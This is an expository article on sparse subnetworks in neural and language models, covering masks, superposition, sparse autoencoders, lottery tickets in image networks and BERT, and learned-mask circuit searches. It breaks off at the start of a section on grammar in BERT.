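# Sparse subnetworks in large language models and what they show about learned representations

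## What a sparse subnetwork is and what it could show

A sparse subnetwork is a small part of a neural network's weights that can do some or all of the whole network's work. Researchers look for one by switching off most of the weights and testing what the rest can still do. Engineers are interested in sparse subnetworks because smaller networks need less memory and energy, and *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of more than 300 papers, focuses mostly on these savings. Sparse subnetworks might also help people understand how networks work inside. If a tenth of the weights is enough for a task, those weights may hold what the network learned about the task, and a person may be able to understand them.

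That hope raises the questions of whether researchers have studied sparse subnetworks in very large, general language models or only in small ones, and whether finding such a subnetwork shows how the model represents what it has learned. Model size is usually measured by the number of parameters, which are the weights and the few other values learned in training. The research covers models ranging from fewer than 100 million parameters to 176 billion.

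### Weights, layers and masks

A neural network computes its output through a series of simple arithmetic steps. Each unit (or neuron) in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function to produce its activation. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

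Nearly all large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their layout in a form that suits the search for subnetworks. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information from one token's position to another's. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), made of units like those just described, works on each position separately. Each layer reads from the list and adds its result to it, so the list is a running sum of everything the earlier layers have written. This running sum is called the residual stream, and it is the only channel between layers. The channel is narrow, since a single MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions.

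A mask $m$ is a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as a layer's weights $W$. The product $m \odot W$ multiplies the two grids entry by entry, so a one keeps a weight and a zero switches it off. For a layer with two units (the rows) and three inputs (the columns):

$$
W=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&-0.1&0.4\\0.05&-1.2&0.2\end{pmatrix},\quad
m=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
m\odot W=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0&0.4\\0&-1.2&0\end{pmatrix}
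$$

Three of the six weights are now zero, so the sparsity is 50%. On the input (1, 2, 1), the full layer computes the sums 1.1 and −2.15, and the masked layer computes 1.3 and −2.4. After a ReLU, the activations are 1.1 and 0 in the full layer and 1.3 and 0 in the masked layer. Whether 1.3 is close enough to 1.1 depends on how the difference affects later layers.

The mask in this example follows the simplest rule for pruning a trained network, keeping only the largest weights, in this case three. A mask can also be learned, and it can cover whole units instead of single weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues put a gate on each unit, either open or shut, and train the gates to keep performance on one task high and the number of open gates low. The units and connections that remain form a circuit, which is a set of units and connections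 that together carry out one behaviour.

Ablation means switching off a unit to see what changes, and it can be done in several ways. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to zero, a value that later layers may never have received in training. Mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues use, fixes the activation at its average. Resampling ablation replaces it with the unit's activation on another input. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the choice of method can change which circuit a search recovers from the same model on the same task.

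### Three things called sparse

Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero, whatever the input. Activation sparsity means that most units are inactive on any one input, and it can occur even when no weights are zero. For example, the second unit of the full layer above is inactive on (1, 2, 1) but active on (1, −2, 1), where its sum is 2.65.

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes language models trained with a penalty on activity. On average, fewer than 30 units per layer are active in these models, though the number varies with the layer and the token. Most current models don't have activations that are exactly zero, so Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how much sparsity a model's MLP layers tolerate. They found that the potential for sparsity grows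 with model size. Weight sparsity and activation sparsity can also differ widely within one model. In the sparsest transformers that Gao and colleagues trained, about one in a thousand weights and one in four activations are nonzero.

A mixture of experts is sparse in another sense. It replaces the single MLP in a block with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. With 64 experts and two per token, each token uses one thirty-second of the expert weights. This saves computation, but none of the weights can be removed, because almost every weight inside every expert is nonzero and the router may send the next token to experts that this one skipped. Gao and colleagues therefore class such models as dense in their weights. This density matters for studying circuits because a unit inside an expert still connects to nearly every dimension of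 the residual stream.

### Representations, features and superposition

A model's representation of an input is the pattern of internal activity that encodes information about it. Representations would be easy to read if each unit stood for one property. Some units in image networks respond only to one property, such as curves that face a certain way, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such units seem rare in large language models. It instead describes a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the state of the layer is $x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots$. A unit that stands for one property is the special case where a feature's direction lies along one axis. This description is an assumption, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent evidence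 that some features have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

A layer can represent more features than it has units by using directions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in separate dimensions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

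Rarity matters because features interfere more when they are active together. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, which a threshold can remove. If both neighbours of an absent feature are active at that strength, the false reading doubles to 0.62 and is hard to tell from a real one. But if two features are independent and each is present in a tenth of inputs, they occur together in only one input in a hundred.

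Elhage and colleagues conjectured from this that ordinary networks noisily simulate larger, highly sparse networks in which every feature has its own unit. Gao and colleagues describe the same view, that a dense model approximates "a much larger untangled sparse network". A sparse subnetwork might therefore reveal representations, because one behaviour presumably needs only a small part of the imagined network. A mask that isolates the behaviour might also isolate where the ordinary network simulates that small part.

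There is a catch, though. The imagined network is larger than the dense model, and a subnetwork is smaller. Deleting weights does not separate two features that share a unit, so a unit that survives the mask may be as mixed as before. (The work of Gao and colleagues, who train transformers with sparse weights from the start, is one response to this.)

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate mixed features without changing the model's weights. It is a second network that represents the model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, take an activation vector $x$ from the model and compute a longer list of coefficients, $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$. They then rebuild the vector as $\hat{x} = M^{T}c$, a sum of the rows of $M$, each multiplied by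 its coefficient. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert c\rVert_1$, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second pushes most coefficients to zero. Each row of $M$ is a candidate feature. One feature they found activates on certain apostrophes, and ablating it mainly lowers the model's prediction of a following "s", as in "let's". Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, also used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer transformer.

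Researchers don't yet know how well the conjecture describes real language models. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks trained on synthetic data, and wrote that it was very unclear what carried over to real models. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, object that most later work kept the same idealised setting, in which features are rare and uncorrelated. *Circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math* gives a theoretical construction that fits many small circuits into one network. Each circuit uses a small fraction of the units, and doubling the network's width roughly quadruples the number of circuits that fit. The construction shows that a network could hold these circuits, but not that training produces them.

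Two other results have opposite implications for masks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the units of MLP layers are as sparse a basis for features as SAEs are. If that holds widely, features are less mixed across units than the conjecture suggests, and a mask over units is more useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) examine the weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. When features share units, some weights link two features only as a by-product of the sharing. They consider these interference weights a central obstacle to explaining a model in general rather than one example at a time. A mask that keeps the largest weights has no way to exclude interference weights.

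### Fidelity, control and stability

A subnetwork can do well on a task and still be a poor guide to the model it came from. Each of three checks detects a different way this can happen.

Fidelity measures whether the subnetwork computes its answer the same way as the full model. Suppose the full model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" because it tracks the subject of the sentence, while a mask leaves only weights that match the verb to the nearest noun. The subnetwork would still continue "The keys to the boxes" with "are" and get a perfect score on a test made up of such sentences, but it would continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". A common measure is the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the subnetwork and the full model disagree, but it reveals this kind of difference only if the inputs include sentences that expose it. *MechRL* (2026) also tests whether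 the subnetwork is necessary, in which case ablating it from the full model should make the behaviour collapse.

The scoring can also be too lenient. Makou and colleagues searched for the circuits that models use to copy a token from earlier in a sequence (after A B C D … A B C, the answer is D). They scored each circuit once with only the connections the search had selected, and once with every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected connection. The second method, which most circuit studies use in some form, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

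A control tests whether the same search also succeeds where there is nothing to find, such as in a network with random weights. A network of 30 random weights has $2^{30}$ possible masks, about a billion. Suppose the test has 20 yes-or-no items and each masked network answers them as if by tossing a coin. Each mask then has a one in $2^{20}$ chance of a perfect score, so about a thousand masks should get one. A thorough search would find one of these masks even though the network had learned nothing.

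This problem has occurred with SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models, which are open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They had another language model describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted where the feature fires. In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. A measure of how widely each feature's firing spreads across tokens did separate them. Features from the random copies fired mostly on one token or a few at every depth, while those from the trained models fired on more tokens in later layers. So it is the score that fails to distinguish the two, and SAEs may still recover something the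 models learned in training.

Many circuit studies make a weaker comparison, with random subgraphs of the same model. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports a circuit with 0.4% of a model's nodes that matched the model better than at least 80% of random circuits did, even when the random circuits were up to about 60% of the model's size. The task was to complete sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The comparison shows that the choice of nodes matters, but not what the same search would find in an untrained model.

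A stability check tests whether another random seed or method finds the same subnetwork. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tested every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each had several hundred possible interpretations of what its units were doing. A search that finds one of the 85 has found one way to compute XOR with those weights, and a second search may well find another.

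Language models are too large for such a count, but repeated searches suggest the same conclusion. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found very different circuits after small changes to the data or settings. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the same problem when a different set of examples is used for the same concept.

How much this matters depends on whether the searches found different mechanisms or only different connections. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the copying task from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using common tokens for some searches and rare ones for others. The circuits' connections differed, but a circuit found on rare tokens also worked on common ones, and in every model above 70 million parameters a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.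 This suggests that the mechanism is stable even though the exact connections are not. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, varied the wording of the prompts instead and concluded that different templates tend to activate different circuits. To tell whether two searches picked different parts of one mechanism or found two mechanisms, a researcher has to run each circuit on the inputs used to find the other.

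## Lottery tickets from small image networks to BERT, 2018 to 2022

Pruning can remove more than 90% of a trained network's weights without lowering its accuracy. But when researchers trained the pruned network from new random weights, it usually ended up less accurate than the full one. Frankle and Carbin (2018) found in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that the pruned network trains well if its weights start from the same random values they had in the full network.

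The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense network with random weights contains a subnetwork that, trained alone, matches the full network's test accuracy in at most as many training steps. Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket because its connections happened to receive initial weights that suit training. Suppose the full network starts from weights $\theta_0$ and reaches its lowest validation loss (its error on held-out examples) at step $j$, with test accuracy $a$. Under the hypothesis, there is a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, with far fewer ones than the network has weights, such that a network starting from $m\odot\theta_0$ reaches its lowest validation loss at some step $j'\le j$ with test accuracy $a'\ge a$.

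The weights of a winning ticket are still random when its training begins, so any information it contains from the full network's training must be in the mask.

### Train, prune, reset, repeat

Frankle and Carbin find tickets by iterative magnitude pruning, which works as follows:

1. Give a dense network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero, and record the removal in the mask.
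4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is small enough, then train what is left.

Each pruning round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so $0.8^n$ of the original weights are left after $n$ rounds. Ten rounds leave about 10.7%, and fifteen leave about 3.5%.

Frankle and Carbin's smallest test case was a network with 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. With 21.1% of its weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network and was slightly more accurate. Its performance fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6% of the weights remained. Frankle and Carbin then kept the masks but drew new random weights. These networks began to lose accuracy with 21.1% of the weights left, while those with their original starting weights didn't until 2.9%. So the mask alone doesn't explain the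 result, at least in this network. In two of the somewhat larger networks they trained on small photographs, however, moderately pruned versions maintained or even improved accuracy with new random weights.

They also conjectured that ordinary training works by finding and training a well-initialised subset of the weights. Dense networks would then be easier to train because they contain more candidate subsets. They described this conjecture as untested. The existence of tickets does not establish it, because a subset that can learn a task alone may not be the one that learns it inside the full network.

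The search takes a lot of computation because every round includes a complete training run. Ten rounds need ten runs to produce the mask and an eleventh to train the ticket. The later runs take almost as much computation as the first, because ordinary hardware still multiplies by the zeros unless special software skips them. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, report that the search took 3,058 epochs (passes through the training data) for a small image network with 1.44% of its weights left. That is consistent with nineteen rounds that each keep 80% of the remaining weights, since $0.8^{19}$ is 1.44%, plus one final run. Faster methods in their comparison took 160 to 320 epochs. Training a large language model once from random weights is expensive, and the full search would multiply that expense by ten or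 twenty.

### Why larger networks needed a later starting point

The procedure soon failed on larger image networks. When Frankle, Carbin and two other researchers applied it to ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, the subnetwork was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the full network and only 0.6 points more accurate than a subnetwork with a random mask. They addressed this with rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values from an early step of training instead of their initial values. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) gives about 1% of the way through training as a common choice for that step.

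The explanation they offer concerns the randomness of training. Training adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, and the examples come in random order. To measure how much the order matters, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for $k$ steps and made two copies. They finished training each copy with a different order of examples, which gave final weights $W_1$ and $W_2$. Then they tested the networks on the straight line between the two, whose weights are $\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2$ for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $E$ is the error of a network, the barrier between the copies is

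$$
\max_{\alpha}\,E\big(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2\big)\;-\;\tfrac12\big(E(W_1)+E(W_2)\big).
$$

When the barrier is close to zero, the copies have linear mode connectivity. They lie in the same low-error region, and a weighted average of them works as well as either one. Frankle and colleagues counted barriers under 2 percentage points as zero.

Most full networks failed this test when the copies split at the start of training. ResNet-20, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, misclassifies about 8% of images in a ten-class task, but a network with weights midway between those of two such copies misclassified 90%, the same as random guessing. This increase in error disappeared if the copies split after 3% of training. For ResNet-50, it disappeared when they split after 20%.

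Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on pruned networks at the highest sparsities where the method could succeed. The subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when their copies were linearly connected. This happened after rewinding to 0.8% of training for ResNet-20 and 5.5% for ResNet-50. Except in the small digit network, subnetworks with random masks, or with the right masks and new random weights, had large barriers at every rewinding point and never matched the full network's accuracy.

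A likely reason is that a mask comes from the end of one training run. As long as the order of examples can still send training to a different region, a mask that suits the region where one run ended may not suit the region where the next one ends. In the experiments, connectivity and accuracy appear together, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Changes to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, provide some further support. Frankle and Carbin had used a lower or more gradual learning rate to find tickets in medium-sized networks without rewinding, and the same changes also removed the barrier.

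With rewinding, the surviving weights retain a little of what the full network learned, so the full network's training can help the subnetwork through those weights as well as through the mask. The linear test is narrower than the stability check because both copies share one mask and one set of early weights, so it doesn't test whether a search from other random weights would find a comparable mask.

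### Tickets in language models

The largest language model put through the full cycle from random weights appears to be a translation transformer with 210 million parameters, described in *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019). Its tickets kept 99% of the translation score at about 67% sparsity, with late rewinding and with the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each token) left dense. There seems to be no published run on a model with billions of parameters, although wider pruning research has reached models more than 800 times the size of this transformer.

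BERT is a transformer that its developers pretrained to predict hidden words in text. Users then fine-tune it by training it further on a particular task. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) avoided repeating the pretraining by treating the pretrained weights as the initial ones. In each round, they fine-tuned the 110-million-parameter version of BERT on one task, removed 10% of the remaining weights and reset the others to their pretrained values. Even for the hidden-word task, a round took about 10,000 training steps, compared with a million in the original pretraining.

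They found tickets for all eleven tasks they tried, at sparsities from 40% to 90%. They counted a subnetwork as a ticket if its score was within one standard deviation of full BERT's. The table shows seven of the tasks, each at the highest sparsity where they found a ticket. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for question answering, which is scored by overlap with the right answer, and grammaticality, which is scored by a correlation multiplied by 100.

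| Task | Sparsity | Full BERT | Ticket | Random mask, pretrained weights | Ticket's mask, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question from a passage (SQuAD) | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 |
| Judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Judge the sentiment of a sentence (SST-2) | 60% | 92.1 | 91.9 | 83.1 | 80.2 |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
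| Predict hidden words | 70% | 63.5 | 63.2 | 32.3 | 14.4 |
| Judge whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| Resolve a pronoun (WNLI) | 90% | 54.9 | 54.9 | 53.5 | 53.5 |

The last two columns show that both the mask and the pretrained weights matter on most tasks. WNLI is the exception. Full BERT does little better than chance on this yes-or-no task, and a random mask does almost as well. A ticket that matches full BERT at 90% sparsity therefore means little here.

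Rewinding BERT tickets to a point partway through fine-tuning, rather than to the pretrained weights, brought no clear gain on any of the fine-tuning tasks and lowered the score on two tasks with small training sets. Pretraining seems to play the same role for BERT as the early phase of training does for large image networks.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a mask found on one task works for others. They fixed the sparsity at 70%, reset the weights to their pretrained values and fine-tuned on each of the other tasks. Masks from only three of the eleven tasks transferred to more than two others, although many more did if a loss of 2.5 percentage points was acceptable. The hidden-word mask was the most general, doing as well on every task as the mask found on that task at the same sparsity. Chen and colleagues found this unsurprising, because BERT was pretrained to predict hidden words.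 A mask made by simply removing the smallest pretrained weights, with no rounds of retraining, did as well in only four cases.

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, masks seemed to transfer better when the source task had more training examples. The mask from WNLI, which has 640 examples, transferred to no other task, while the mask from MNLI, which has about 393,000, transferred to four. They saw no evidence that masks transfer best between similar tasks, as one would expect if a mask reflected what BERT had learned about a task. The masks for different fine-tuning tasks also shared a large fraction of their removed weights. A failure to transfer may therefore often reflect a poor search on little data, and it is weak evidence that two tasks use different parts of the model.

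*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) examines subnetworks made by removing whole attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and whole MLP layers, in the hope that the properties of "good" subnetworks might explain how BERT works. But after fine-tuning, the "bad" subnetworks performed comparably to the good ones. Chen and colleagues, who removed single weights, found large differences between their tickets and random masks, so the outcome may depend on the size of the pieces removed. In either case, a good score after fine-tuning shows that a subnetwork can learn the task, but not that full BERT relies on the same weights, which is what the fidelity check tests.

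### Same translations, different internal activity

Movva and Zhao (2020), in *Dissecting Lottery Ticket Transformers*, came closer to a fidelity check by comparing the internal activity of sparse and dense versions of an English–German translation model. Unlike Frankle and Carbin, they left the surviving weights as they were after each round and reset the learning rate to its value halfway through training. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) calls this learning-rate rewinding. Because their sparse models continue from the trained dense model instead of restarting from early weights, they are not strictly lottery tickets.

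After seven rounds of pruning, 79% of the weights outside the embeddings were zero, as were 66.4% of all weights. The model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell only slightly, from 27.77 to 27.61. Movva and Zhao then trained probes for eighteen tasks on the activations of the encoder, the half of the model that processes the English sentence. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations.

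The probes did equally well at every sparsity on many of the tasks, including part of speech. They got worse on three: identifying the function of a preposition, identifying the role of its object, and finding words that refer to the same thing. This decline began at 56.5% sparsity, before the translation score dropped. A larger probe could not recover the loss, so the information was probably damaged and not just harder to read. On two other tasks, which involve finding linked words in a sentence, probes did better on the sparser models. That advantage disappeared with the larger probe, which shows that the dense model held the same information in a form that a simple probe could not easily use.

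They also compared activity unit by unit, this time including a model pruned once more, to about 70% sparsity. For 99.8% of the units in the dense model, the unit in the sparse model with the most similar activity was the same unit. This is not strong evidence that pruning preserves a network's organisation, because the weights were never reset and each unit began every round with the function it had already learned. In a real lottery ticket, whose weights are reset before retraining, the units might well learn different functions.

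Even with this advantage, the activity changed. In the decoder, which produces the German sentence, the average correlation between matched units was 0.82 in the first layer and 0.71 in the sixth. All the units changed somewhat, rather than a few dropping out while the rest stayed the same. The sparse model's early layers also became more like its later ones. On a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and rescaling, the similarity between the encoder's second and sixth layers was 0.74 in the sparse model and 0.67 in the dense one. Movva and Zhao infer that the sparse model does more of its encoding in the early layers. Pruning can therefore change what the model represents and where, even when it barely changes the translation score.

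### What a mask encodes

When Frankle and Carbin kept a ticket's mask but drew new random weights, they changed both the size and the sign of each weight. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, separated the two and found that new weights train well if they keep the original signs. *Find A Winning Sign* pursued the same idea six years later. Zhou and colleagues also found masks, called supermasks, that let an untrained network do far better than chance, so choosing which weights to keep can partly replace training them.

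A mask can also hold structure from the data. In a fully connected image network, each unit starts with a connection to every pixel. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* studies how repeated pruning leaves these units connected to small patches of neighbouring pixels. Designers of image networks normally build in this local arrangement by hand, because nearby pixels tend to belong together, but here the mask acquires it through training.

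*Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022) gives a geometric account. A network's $d$ weights are a point in $d$-dimensional space. A mask that keeps $k$ of them confines training to a flat $k$-dimensional slice where all the other weights are zero. The paper claims that a ticket's mask encodes more than a list of large weights, because the slice it selects gives access to a region of low error. *The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) likewise describes tickets as staying in the same low-error basin as the pruned solution. This helps explain why a ticket can be trained, but error is a single number, so two networks in a low-error region may use different features to achieve it.

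*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) studies the features themselves in tiny networks whose task is fully known. Each network has to determine whether a logical formula is true. The formula is true when at least one of its clauses is true, and each clause is true when four particular yes-or-no inputs are all on. Most of the example networks have 16 or 32 hidden units.

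The network first mixes its inputs through a matrix $C_0$, and its hidden layer then applies weights $W_1$. The entries of $W_1$ look like noise, but a pattern is visible in the product $C_1=W_1C_0$, which gives the effect of each original input on each hidden unit. If a unit provides evidence for a clause, its four entries for that clause are all positive. If a unit counts against the formula, it typically has one positive entry and three negative ones. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns codes, and measure how far a unit is from a code by counting the entries that have the wrong sign or are too weak.

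In one example, the trained dense network was 97.8% accurate. Keeping only the largest quarter of the weights in $W_1$ cut its accuracy to 72.5%. Applying the same mask to the initial values of $W_1$ gave 85.6% accuracy before any retraining and 96.3% after. The mask had this effect because each entry of $C_1$ is a sum over many weights, so removing some of them changes the whole pattern. In this case, it created many correct codes at once.

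The places that a ticket preserves were already close to a correct code at initialisation. Training strengthened some of these and discarded others, especially on units that already carried several clauses. Such competition would be expected under superposition.

The retrained sparse network often put a clause's code on a different unit from before. In the example, one clause moved from a crowded unit to another that had room for it. The sparse and dense networks reached similar accuracy with quite different arrangements of codes. In this setting, then, a ticket preserves a set of patterns that can coexist, but a map of its units would not reliably describe the dense network. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claims to small networks that compute logical formulas. The same measurements are not yet possible in a language model because nobody knows the right codes in advance.

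### What the hypothesis has been worth

Researchers disagree about whether all this work was worthwhile. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, accept that tickets exist in many networks, but they class the hypothesis with phenomena that matter little in practice. Finding a ticket requires training the dense network first, which defeats the purpose of saving training. The search is also sensitive to training settings, and current hardware may gain little from scattered zeros. They quote Frankle, who said in 2023 that he didn't think people should be working on lottery tickets as a research area, though he still saw lessons in the original paper. Jeffares and van der Schaar also see an indirect benefit, since the idea that a few weights matter most has influenced methods that store weights at lower precision or fine-tune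 only a small part of a model.

Others treat the computation required as a problem to solve. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, list efficiency and scalability among the open issues and propose a shared platform for experiments. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) instead treats the hypothesis as evidence that a network's capacity to learn a task is unevenly spread over its weights, which is useful whether or not tickets save any computation.

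Arora and Teuscher have made the most direct attempt to reduce the computation required. They freeze the weights at an early training step and learn a probability of keeping each one, so a single search considers whole masks instead of ranking weights one by one. In one version, the search looks for a mask whose outputs stay close to the dense network's, which is closer to a test of fidelity than task accuracy alone. With 1.44% of ResNet-20's weights left, this method reached 80.3% accuracy in 320 epochs, while iterative pruning with rewinding reached 80.9% in 3,058. At about half that density, the new method reached 74.0% and iterative pruning 68.3%. Their experiments are on image classification, so they do not show whether the method would also reduce computation for a language model.

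## Finding the subnetwork for one behaviour, 2019 to 2026

A lottery ticket still needs training after the search. Another kind of search keeps a trained network's weights fixed and learns only the mask. If the masked network then performs a task, the ability may already have been in the trained weights. But the mask can also contribute substantially, so the search needs a way to separate its contribution from that of the weights.

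### Learning a mask while the weights stay frozen

A network with $d$ weights has $2^d$ possible masks, too many to try one by one. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, changes each number slightly in the direction that lowers the error, but a gate that must be 0 or 1 can't change slightly. The usual solution is to let each gate take values between 0 and 1 during the search and round it at the end.

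Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, call their version subnetwork probing. Each weight $\phi_i$ has a gate $Z_i$, which depends on a learned number $\theta_i$ and on a fresh random number $U_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$
S_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{U_i}{1-U_i}+\theta_i\Big)\right),\qquad Z_i=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,S_i-0.1)\big)
$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how gradually it does so. The second formula stretches that range a little and clips the ends, so that the gate can be exactly 0 or 1. The gate is fully shut when $S_i$ is below 1/12 and fully open when $S_i$ is above 11/12. With $\beta=2/3$, a gate with $\theta_i=0$ is fully shut on 17% of draws, fully open on 17% and partly open on the rest. A gate with $\theta_i=5$ is fully open on 97% of draws and fully shut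 on about one in 700. Gradient descent can therefore adjust $\theta_i$ in small steps until the gate is almost always open or almost always shut.

The search minimises the following loss over a set $D$ of examples $x$ with correct answers $y$:

$$
\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{E}_U\Big[L\big(f(x;\phi\odot Z),\,y\big)\Big]\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}P(Z_i>0)
$$

The first term is the masked network's error on the task. The second is the expected share of gates that are not shut, multiplied by a penalty $\lambda$. A gate tends to stay open only if shutting it would raise the error by more than the penalty for keeping it open. Cao and colleagues keep $\lambda$ at zero for the first quarter of training, raise it steadily over the next half and then hold it constant. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same gates and applies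 a threshold at the end to set each one to 0 or 1.

### What a mask can do with random weights

A network with random weights recognises handwritten digits no better than chance (10%). Zhou and colleagues trained such a network, noted which weights ended up largest, then restored those weights to their original random values and set the rest to zero. Accuracy rose to nearly 40%. It reached 80% when they kept only weights that ended up large without changing sign, and 86% when they also replaced each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the last two methods gave 24% and 41%.

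Their explanation is that the weights the mask sets to zero were mostly moving towards zero during training anyway, so applying the mask does part of the training in one step. To support this, they froze the removed weights at their initial values instead of at zero, and the networks usually did worse.

These masks came from a trained copy of the network, so they carried some information from training. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, learned the mask directly and left the weights at their initial random values. Inside a wide version of ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork that matched a smaller, fully trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

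A count of the possible masks explains how this can happen. Suppose a mask keeps 1% of a million weights. The number of bits needed to specify which ones is

$$
\log_2\binom{10^6}{10^4}\;\approx\;10^6\left(0.01\log_2\frac{1}{0.01}+0.99\log_2\frac{1}{0.99}\right)\;\approx\;81{,}000.
$$

This mask can hold 81,000 bits of information, equivalent to the answers to 81,000 yes-or-no questions. Because the search uses the task's examples to choose the mask, the mask can encode a solution even when the underlying weights contain none. At 50% sparsity the capacity is about a million bits, so this is even more possible when the search uses a weak penalty or none.

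Testing the subnetwork on new examples can show that the mask has not simply memorised answers. It doesn't remove the problem, though, because the ImageNet result shows that a learned mask can generalise just as learned weights can.

A random-weight baseline must therefore use the same examples, the same kind of gates and the same final sparsity, and the search should do clearly worse on the random copy. The gap between the two scores is the part that training can explain, and the raw score is not. It also matters which parts of the copy are random. If the copy keeps its trained token embeddings, the gap measures what the layers above them learned. If everything is random, the embeddings alone could be responsible for the gap. And a large gap might partly mean that random weights are harder to search. (Another control keeps the trained weights and gives the search a nonsense task.)

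### Grammar in BERT

Cao and colleagues included this baseline in their own study. They started from a known problem with probes like those Movva and Zhao used. A probe adds its own weights, so it may learn the task instead of finding it in the model. A mask only removes weights, so they hoped it would be less able to learn a task by itself.

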